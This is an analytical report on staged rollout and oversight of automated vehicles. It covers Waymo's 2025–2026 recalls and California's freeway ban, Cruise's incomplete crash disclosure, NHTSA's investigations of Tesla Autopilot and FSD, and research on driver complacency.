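| Remote software fixes | Known faults, across a whole fleet within days | Cases the fix doesn't cover, and new faults it introduces | The company |
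| Recall | Known defects, on the public record | A remedy that doesn't work | Usually the company, though NHTSA can order one |
| Permit restriction | Repeated failures that the company hasn't fixed | Anything outside the state | State regulators, where the state requires permits |

### What tests find before release

In simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without endangering anyone. Liu and colleagues tried their two-part test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track.

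The first part covered 14 basic skills. For each skill, the researchers modelled test cases on real traffic and graded them by difficulty. To test how the car responded when another car cut in, for example, they drew on 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded each case by how hard the automated car would have to brake. They ran every case three times, and the car failed a skill if it collided even once. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It followed other cars safely, obeyed traffic lights and stopped for people on marked crossings, but it hit people who crossed elsewhere in 79% of cases. It also failed the left turn across oncoming traffic, though it collided in fewer than 3% of those cases.

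In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps through simulated traffic. The researchers estimated that it would crash once every 332 miles in ordinary conditions. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles.

The laps also revealed faults nobody had been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one position, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. An engineer writing test cases by hand would probably not have put the other car there. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

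The researchers gave Autoware the true position of everything around it, so they tested its decisions but not its ability to perceive its surroundings. They also kept to dry daytime streets with a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit. On the physical track, they tested two of the skills on a Tesla running an older version of FSD, using a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row, so the track test mainly demonstrated that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help.

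After simulation, companies test on public roads with trained safety drivers, who can prevent a crash only if they are paying attention. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 had a safety driver. Coren (2018) reports in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* that three months later a Waymo minivan crashed after its driver fell asleep and accidentally switched off the software. Ordinary car owners have less training than either driver.

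California therefore treats the removal of the safety driver as a separate step. When Waymo became the first company allowed to test there without a safety driver, 60 others were allowed to test only with one. A company needs a further permit to offer its cars commercially. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued this permit to Cruise and Waymo on 30 September 2021 (California DMV, 2021). Paid passenger service also requires approval from the Public Utilities Commission.

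### How many crashes before anyone notices

Starting with a small fleet limits risk largely because fewer cars drive fewer miles. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, and School Bus Fleet reports that there were about 2,000 of them. That is roughly 1,000 miles a week per car.

Suppose a new version of the software has a hidden fault that causes one serious crash every ten million miles. That is half as often as human drivers in Waymo's cities have serious crashes, so the fleet as a whole could still look safe. Suppose also that the first crash reveals the fault, but the company needs some time to work out what happened and withdraw the cars. Then:

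**expected serious crashes = 1 + crashes per week × weeks until withdrawal**

| Fleet | Average wait for the first crash | Total if withdrawn after one day | After two weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars | About two years | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 100,000 cars | 17 hours | 2.4 | 21 | 81 |

A company with 100 cars can take two months to investigate a serious crash, and a second is unlikely in that time, but if it has 100,000 cars, a two-week delay results in another 20 serious crashes.

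But few companies would keep a fleet at 100 cars for two years. If a company expands after six months, there is a 77% chance that the small fleet will have had no serious crash from this fault. If the company then went straight to 100,000 cars, the larger fleet would probably have the same fault.

Smaller steps help a great deal. If the company runs 1,000 cars for the next six months, the chance that the fault causes no crash in either stage falls to about 6%. At 1,000 cars, a two-week delay adds only 0.2 expected crashes. So a company that expands tenfold every six months, and stops when it finds a fault, will probably find this one after a single serious crash.

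Counting near misses could reveal the fault sooner. If the fault produces a hundred visible near misses for every serious crash, a fleet of 100 cars will have about one near miss a week. But NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, so most near misses never reach the agency that way. When the agency began investigating a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus, it reasoned that a fleet covering two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before.

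All this assumes the fault is equally likely to appear in any mile. A fault that appears only in floodwater could go undetected through any number of dry miles.

### Roads that change overnight

Limiting the operating conditions works well for permanent features of a place, such as mountain roads, but less well when a previously suitable road changes. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that even a delivery truck with only a few destinations has to cope with closures and detours.

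On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded, impassable stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software could slow down for standing water and then drive into it. Waymo first responded by restricting the conditions in which the cars drove.

California's updated regulations address part of this problem. Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials can now declare an area temporarily off limits, and that driverless cars already inside must leave. This helps with a fire or a police siege if officials have time to issue the order, but it does little when a patrol car starts slowing traffic on a freeway without warning.

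### The freeway case

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more such incidents followed on 19 April. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures.

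On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who described a car going through cones and speeding away from the police, and who "felt utterly helpless".

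The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes. On 8 June the company decided to recall 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had driven into them. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It returned to Bay Area freeways around the end of July.

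The repair did not prevent further incidents. Waymo counted eight more in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

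On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. A spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May.

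The order became public on 17 November. By then, Waymo had also suspended freeway driving outside California to "evaluate our performance", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The wider pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles. The cars could still use city streets, and Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

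On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars. It still had no final remedy at the end of the month, so the cars are staying off freeways. To return them to freeways in California, Waymo has to prove that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV has given no date for their return.

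### Whether the freeway case shows control

Several facts here support the case for staged rollout. Waymo reports no collision or injury from the autumn incidents in closed lanes. The company was able to take its entire fleet off freeways without bringing any cars into a workshop, and its city service continued. California acted six days after the Burlingame incident, without waiting for a crash. Waymo might have encountered fewer real closures if it had spent those years in private testing.

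The weak point was the decision to return the cars to freeways. The federal recall process did not require anyone outside Waymo to test the June software first. Waymo was also slower to stop the second time. In May it restricted freeway driving one day after the incidents, but its cars were still on freeways on 9 November, more than five weeks after a new series of incidents began.

The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety. Eleven incidents without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident, by the same reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles without a death. Construction workers were most at risk because they would have no vehicle around them for protection.

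Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That may be right as a rate per mile, but outsiders would need to know how far its cars drove on freeways before and after the repair to check the claim and to tell whether the June software had reduced the problem. Waymo's low crash rates can't resolve either question, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

The controls that limit harm worked well enough that nobody got hurt, but the control that should have verified the repair failed. That is a serious failure for a policy that depends on learning from each stage, because a company that can stop quickly but can't tell whether it has fixed the problem will put its cars back on the road too soon.

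### Other recalls, and whether the fixes held

An earlier repair had also fallen short before the freeway one. In autumn 2025 NHTSA opened its investigation of the Waymo car that had driven around a school bus as children were getting off. The Austin school district then documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses and asked the company to stop driving during the hours when children travel. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

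Waymo said it finished updating the software that month, and it filed a recall in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault could let a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating them.

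On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). A later update may have worked, but police issue a citation only if somebody sees or films the violation and reports it, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

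The second recall of November 2026 concerned police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

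| Recall | Cars or systems | Remedy | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | New software | Not at first; NHTSA is investigating |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Narrower operating conditions to begin with | The first step avoided the hazard without repairing the software |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | New software | No |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | None yet; the cars stay off freeways | Unresolved |
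| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | New software | Too early to tell |

Enough time has passed to judge the software repairs for two faults, and in both cases the first repair was inadequate. This is good reason to doubt that a company can correct whatever goes wrong with an update, although two cases are a small sample and both come from a company whose cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Keeping the cars away from a hazard is more reliable, because the company can enforce a ban on freeways even when it can't predict what the software will do there.

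### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Crash reporting depends on what the company chooses to disclose. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. After a Cruise car hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. On 2 October, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped, but its software misread the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

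Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise's staff had shown video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that its staff had played the whole recording. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

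The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger and the way Cruise had described it. In the three weeks between the crash and the suspension, the rest of the fleet drove with software that could make the same mistake. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its early reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

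A small fleet did limit the harm here, since no second person was dragged. But regulators can't stop the next step over bad results if the company controls what they learn of them. Regulators are safer when they have their own evidence. In Austin, the school district kept its own count of the buses that Waymo cars passed, so nobody had to rely on Waymo to learn of the problem.

### The Cybercab audit

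An American company has to prove little to the federal government before it puts a self-driving car into service. Tesla itself certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets every applicable federal safety standard. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on 3 September 2026, the day a small number of the cars began commercial service in Austin.

The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators want to see the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, in particular how much Tesla relied on its judgment that some federal safety standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. An open audit doesn't establish that Tesla did anything wrong.

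Tesla told the agency that it would gradually add vehicles and places. That is staging in a loose sense, but the audit doesn't prevent Tesla from expanding again while questions remain open. Even a perfect answer wouldn't show that the cars drive well, because the standards mostly cover equipment and construction.

### Approval modelled on drug trials

London and Danks, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that an agency approve driverless cars in phases, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. They argued that ordinary vehicle standards are inadequate for these cars. Engineers can test a brake because they know what it has to do. Cruise control is more complicated, but the driver still judges whether the road suits it. A driverless car has to recognise its situation itself, and nobody can list all the possible situations beforehand.

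The agency would therefore approve what London and Danks call an ensemble: the hardware, the software, and the stated assumptions about where the car will drive and what it will encounter there. A delivery truck on a few fixed routes is a different ensemble from the same truck sent to any address in a city, and each needs its own evidence. On that view, a taxi that moves from city streets to freeways counts as a new product.

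Testing would have three phases.

1. **Early-phase testing** takes place in simulation and on closed tracks. Developers vary the conditions deliberately until the system fails, so that they know where its limits are. Before going further, they give the regulator full details of the system and of the assumptions behind it.
2. **Transitional testing** moves to real roads under close monitoring, starting in ideal conditions and adding difficulty. Developers design drives to examine particular situations. London and Danks consider a claim such as two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative, because it leaves out where the car drove and what it met.
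3. **Confirmatory testing** measures how reliable the system is in uncontrolled traffic over an adequate period. Trained engineers supervise at first, and the company logs and examines each time they intervene. If it changes the system in response, it will often have to repeat some of the tests.

The regulator would approve the car only for the conditions in which it had met the benchmarks, and would keep monitoring it. The regulator could compel the company to hand over all its data, require changes to a car it had already approved, and halt the trial.

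London and Danks concede that their proposal would slow some development, and that other road users would become part of an experiment without consenting. But they argue that some learning has to happen on real roads, and that an agency able to stop the experiment protects the public better than the present system does. They also worry that the industry might come to dominate its regulator.

Unlike a drug, a driverless car keeps changing after approval, because its software is constantly updated. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changes, but a strict version of that rule would delay every change, including urgent repairs. A better rule would let a company withdraw its cars or narrow their operating conditions immediately, and require outside evidence only before it widened them again. In June 2026, that rule would have required supervised drives past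 real freeway closures, with the results sent to a regulator, before any empty car returned. California is now asking for something close to this, seven months after the first incident.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman has long argued that phased deployment can't establish safety by itself. Ten cars drive too few miles for a record without injuries to show that they are safe. If a company takes that record as permission to run a hundred cars, and then a thousand, it may reach a large fleet without ever having had evidence of safety. Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve this, because it leaves the failures that haven't appeared yet. Koopman calls the method "fly-fix-fly", after an old practice in aviation. He wants companies to make a reasoned case that the car is safe, and have outsiders check that case, before removing the safety driver.

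He is right about the small fleet. In the worked example, a dangerous fault had a 77% chance of going undetected for six months in a fleet of 100 cars. The school-bus and freeway repairs also fit his account of fixing failures one at a time.

The best reply is that engineers need tests and analysis to justify believing that a car is safe, and they need staging in case they are wrong. Any written safety case might have missed the exact position of another car that made Autoware fail in a roundabout, or an officer disappearing from view while giving directions. Some faults will get past any analysis, and it is far better to discover them with 1,000 cars on the road than with 100,000. This does not justify a company in offering its small fleet as a substitute for the analysis.

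### Which gates, and who sets them

Stage gates, the conditions a company must meet before it expands, cause some delay because cars are held back while somebody checks the results. Suppose a regulator requires four weeks of supervised testing before Waymo adds 1,000 cars. At 1,000 miles a week each, those cars would have driven four million miles in that time. If they would have replaced average human driving and matched Waymo's record so far, the delay would result in about 12 more injury crashes, roughly one of them serious.

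That is a real drawback, and a company can reasonably object to a check that tests nothing new. But the fault in the worked example, released to 100,000 cars, would cause ten serious crashes a week. A four-week check with even a one in ten chance of catching such a fault before a release on that scale could easily be worth the delay, depending on how many cars it held back and how long the fault would otherwise have gone unfixed.

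The argument against waiting is therefore a weak argument against having gates at all. Waymo already imposes several on itself each time it enters a new city. Supporters of early release and those who want more caution disagree about how many gates there should be, what evidence should be enough to pass them, and whether the company should be the only judge of that evidence. In May 2026 Waymo's own committee took its cars off the freeways, but the company now has to satisfy the DMV before it can put them back on freeways in California.

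## Whether a supervising driver makes partial automation safe

In California, a company needs a separate permit to test a car without a safety driver. But anyone can buy a Level 2 feature and start supervising it the same day, without training. Releasing immature software early carries little risk if owners supervise it well, but otherwise exposes everyone nearby to the software's mistakes.

### Two sets of eyes

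People get tired, glance at their phones and forget to check blind spots. Cameras that face in every direction don't have these problems, though the software behind them may misread a scene that any adult would understand. If the driver and the software each miss one hazard in 100, and their misses are independent, they both miss only one hazard in 10,000.

The software also takes over tedious work, such as steering and braking through two tiring hours of heavy traffic, and a car that keeps to its lane protects a driver who nods off for a moment. TechSpot reports that the Uber driving score of the San Francisco driver who uses FSD for most of his trips rose from 70% to 98%. Uber's app tracks behavior such as braking and acceleration, so the higher score reflects a smoother ride and doesn't show whether he watches the road.

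Supervised cars also supply the driving data that Musk was counting on in 2016. Quartz's *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost* reports that Tesla's customers had driven more than six billion miles with FSD by October 2025. Each time a driver takes over, engineers may get an example of something the software did badly. Six billion miles is also the distance Musk thought regulators would want to see. Tesla passed it over a year ago, but its customers still have to supervise.

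The figure of one in 10,000 is right only if the driver and the software fail independently. They don't if the driver looks away because the software is on, or if low sun dazzles the driver and the cameras at once.

### Why watching is harder than driving

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty of relying on people to supervise automation. She wrote that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, including watching the machine in case it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also lose skills they don't practise, yet they have to take over just when something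 unusual has gone wrong. As a result, the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

Psychologists call the decline in attention "automation complacency". Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured it in 1993 with volunteers in a simple flight simulator. The volunteers did other tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. They caught about 82% of the misses when the system's reliability kept changing and about 33% when it stayed constant.

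Drivers can become complacent without being lazy. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year, the owner will see about one such mistake in eight years. On nearly every trip, the owner will find that watching the road made no difference.

A driver who has looked away also needs time to understand the scene again. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions and relative speeds of the cars. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver can grab the wheel much sooner than that, but would do so without knowing whether the next lane is free.

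At 65 miles an hour on a freeway, a stopped truck five seconds ahead is about 145 metres away. A car that brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 60 metres to stop, so the driver has almost three seconds to notice the truck and start braking. A driver who starts braking after four seconds hits the truck at about 47 miles an hour.

### Three experiments with real cars

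In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, most of them at Volvo Cars, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond. Although reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 of them (28%) hit the object. Many had expected the car to avoid it. People may trust a car more on a test track, where they assume that nobody would let them get hurt. Even so, the result weakens the case for driver monitoring, the sensors and warnings that check whether a driver is watching, because a camera would have rated these drivers as attentive.

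Researchers at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks and filmed them driving on ordinary roads. After a month with a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without the system. The sample is small, but the study followed the same people over time and found that they paid less attention as they got used to the system.

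In 2024 IIHS published a similar study of 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Over time, fewer warnings escalated because the drivers learned to respond to the first reminder. The researchers concluded that warnings change how drivers behave, but that better safeguards are needed to make drivers pay attention.

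All three experiments used simpler software than today's FSD. Driver-monitoring cameras have improved since then, which should make drivers more attentive, but the software also drives better, which gives them less reason to pay attention.

### When a better machine brings no gain

Whether supervised driving gets safer as the software improves depends on two numbers:

**crashes per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × chance that the driver misses a mistake**

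The invented figures below extend the earlier example, in which a Level 2 system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and the driver misses 1% of them.

| Software and driver | Mistakes per million miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, alert driver | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Ten times better, driver just as alert | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Ten times better, driver less alert | 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
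| Ten times better, driver much less alert | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Ten times better, driver often on the phone | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| A thousand times better, driver asleep | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

If the software makes a tenth as many mistakes but the driver becomes more than ten times as likely to miss each one, crashes increase. Even a small loss of attention cancels part of the improvement. Sufficiently good software is safe even if the driver misses every mistake. The dangerous period is when the software is good enough that people stop watching but not good enough to drive alone.

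The calculation leaves out the crashes that the software prevents and the driver alone would have caused. A supervised feature saves lives if it prevents more crashes than it adds. Experiments on attention can't measure that balance, so researchers have to compare the crash records of cars with and without the feature.

### What the insurers found

Automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only when a collision is close, is a useful benchmark for partial automation. The IIHS has found that cars with it have about half as many police-reported crashes in which they run into the vehicle ahead.

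Early findings on partial automation were encouraging, but later findings were less so. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2019), an IIHS affiliate that studies insurance claims, wrote that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist appeared to be preventing crashes, though HLDI could not explain how. IIHS reports that among BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, those with collision warnings and emergency braking had 7% fewer collision claims and 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, had 25% fewer property damage claims. Neither BMW's partial automation system, which also helps with steering, nor Nissan's brought a further statistically significant reduction.

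The extra benefit in these figures came from adaptive cruise control, which is half of what a partial automation system does. But with cruise control alone, the driver still has to steer and therefore has to watch the road.

Insurance claims don't show what kind of road a car was on or whether partial automation was running. *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), an IIHS study, therefore used police reports to examine rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads, which partial automation ought to prevent. BMWs with partial automation crashed no less often than BMWs with only lane departure prevention, while Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates than similar Nissans without it, according to Automotive Dive. However, the Nissans with ProPILOT Assist also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or lower, where few people would use it. Some other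 difference between the cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the result.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", as CarPro (2024) reports. According to Edmunds, emergency braking does better because drivers hardly notice it in normal use, so they leave it on. Emergency braking also divides the work sensibly, because the person drives while the system monitors for rare emergencies. Partial automation reverses these roles and leaves the monitoring to the person, who can get bored.

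These studies don't rule out a benefit from partial automation. A modest effect could fail to reach statistical significance, and the cars were seven to thirteen model years old by 2026. FSD can do far more than either system, but its greater capability could also make drivers less attentive. Any claim that it lowers crash rates therefore needs evidence from cars using FSD.

### Tesla's own figures

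Tesla says it has that evidence. Its finance chief has reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Musk has shown a chart claiming "85% less crashes". Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, two US senators, asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Drawing largely on an investigation by Reuters, they listed four problems:

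- Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group that includes many milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with all vehicles on American roads, which are much older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the five seconds before, while the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. A driver who takes over because the car is doing something dangerous could crash six seconds later.
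- It relied on data that cars transmit automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them.

Correcting the claimed 85% reduction for three of these problems in turn illustrates how much such choices could matter. The size of each correction is invented.

| Correction, added to those above it | Reduction in crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Compare airbag crashes with airbag crashes, if tow-away crashes are twice as common | 70% |
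| Compare with equally new cars, if these have a quarter fewer airbag crashes than average | 60% |
| Add missing crashes, if Tesla's count leaves out one in five | 50% |

Halving the crash rate would still be a large benefit, but larger corrections might leave little of it. Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at junctions they don't trust, the hardest miles count as manual driving and FSD looks safer than it is. The fairest comparison would use Teslas of the same age, on the same kinds of road and in the same weather, with FSD on and off.

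Outsiders can't make that comparison without Tesla's mileage data. The senators say NHTSA recently described the Standing General Order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. The senators want the order to require companies to report mileage, road type, operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot is the best public evidence of how supervision fails. The agency began it after Teslas ran into emergency vehicles at the roadside. By August 2023, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It attributed 165 to other vehicles and set aside 81 more because Autopilot was unrelated to the crash or not fully on.

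In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, killing 14 people and injuring 49. Investigators had enough data on 109 of these crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
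| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A driver already watching the road can stop from 65 miles an hour in that time, but one who first has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing may not be able to. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could see how drivers responded, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78%, they steered that late or not at all.

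These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. The car had found them engaged enough to continue, and they still failed to react.

NHTSA also identified 111 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off Autopilot's automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept running. A firm turn of the wheel was enough to do this. In 43 of the 55 cases that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed within five seconds. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off, whereas the other makers' cars that NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed helping. The agency thought Autopilot's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving at all.

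The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with software that would operate almost anywhere. It also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently contributed.

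A review of crashes can't show how often supervision works, because it leaves out the cases where the driver braked in time to avoid one. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly received automatic data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. The evidence shows that Autopilot's checks let inattentive people keep using it, but not that Teslas crashed more often with Autopilot on than they would have without it.

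### A recall of two million cars

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and sent out a software update with five changes.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without realising it | An optional setting that makes the cruise control switch off as well |
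| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as it is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers lose focus during the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car uses a cabin camera |
| Drivers don't notice warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

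None of these changes stopped people from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Nine were frontal collisions, six followed a loss of grip and five involved accidental cancellation of the automated steering, so all three kinds of crash the agency had identified were still happening.

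NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) raised further doubts. The setting meant to prevent accidental cancellation was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Koopman said he "struggled to believe" that much analysis supported the changes.

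Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, because it might have prevented many others. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on in cars with and without the update, which would let it compare crash rates before and after. Other software changes made in the same period would complicate the comparison.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99% of the total, as having received the update by January 2026. Few mechanical recalls come close to that rate. Tesla's ability to deliver software repairs so widely is an advantage for staged release, but the high completion rate is no evidence that the repair made drivers more attentive.

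### When the driver is watching and it doesn't help

Investigators in the Autopilot case mainly asked whether drivers were paying attention. With FSD, they also have to ask whether an attentive driver has time to intervene.

NHTSA opened its main case on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other drivers reported that their cars crossed double yellow lines or turned onto the wrong side of the road, sometimes with little warning.

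A driver who sees the car stop at a red light has good reason to think it has recognised the light. If it then sets off, the driver has to notice the movement, realise it is a mistake and brake before the car reaches cross traffic. A car accelerating gently from a standstill, at 2 metres per second every second, travels 4 metres in two seconds and 9 metres in three. At a narrow junction, even a good supervisor could brake too late. The agency is therefore investigating whether sudden moves by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision".

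Complaints had risen to 62 by 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked how far cars had driven each month with FSD on and off, and whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. Tesla asked for more time to supply the vehicle data and video, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until 9 March 2026. In June, the two senators still described the agency's investigations of Tesla as ongoing.

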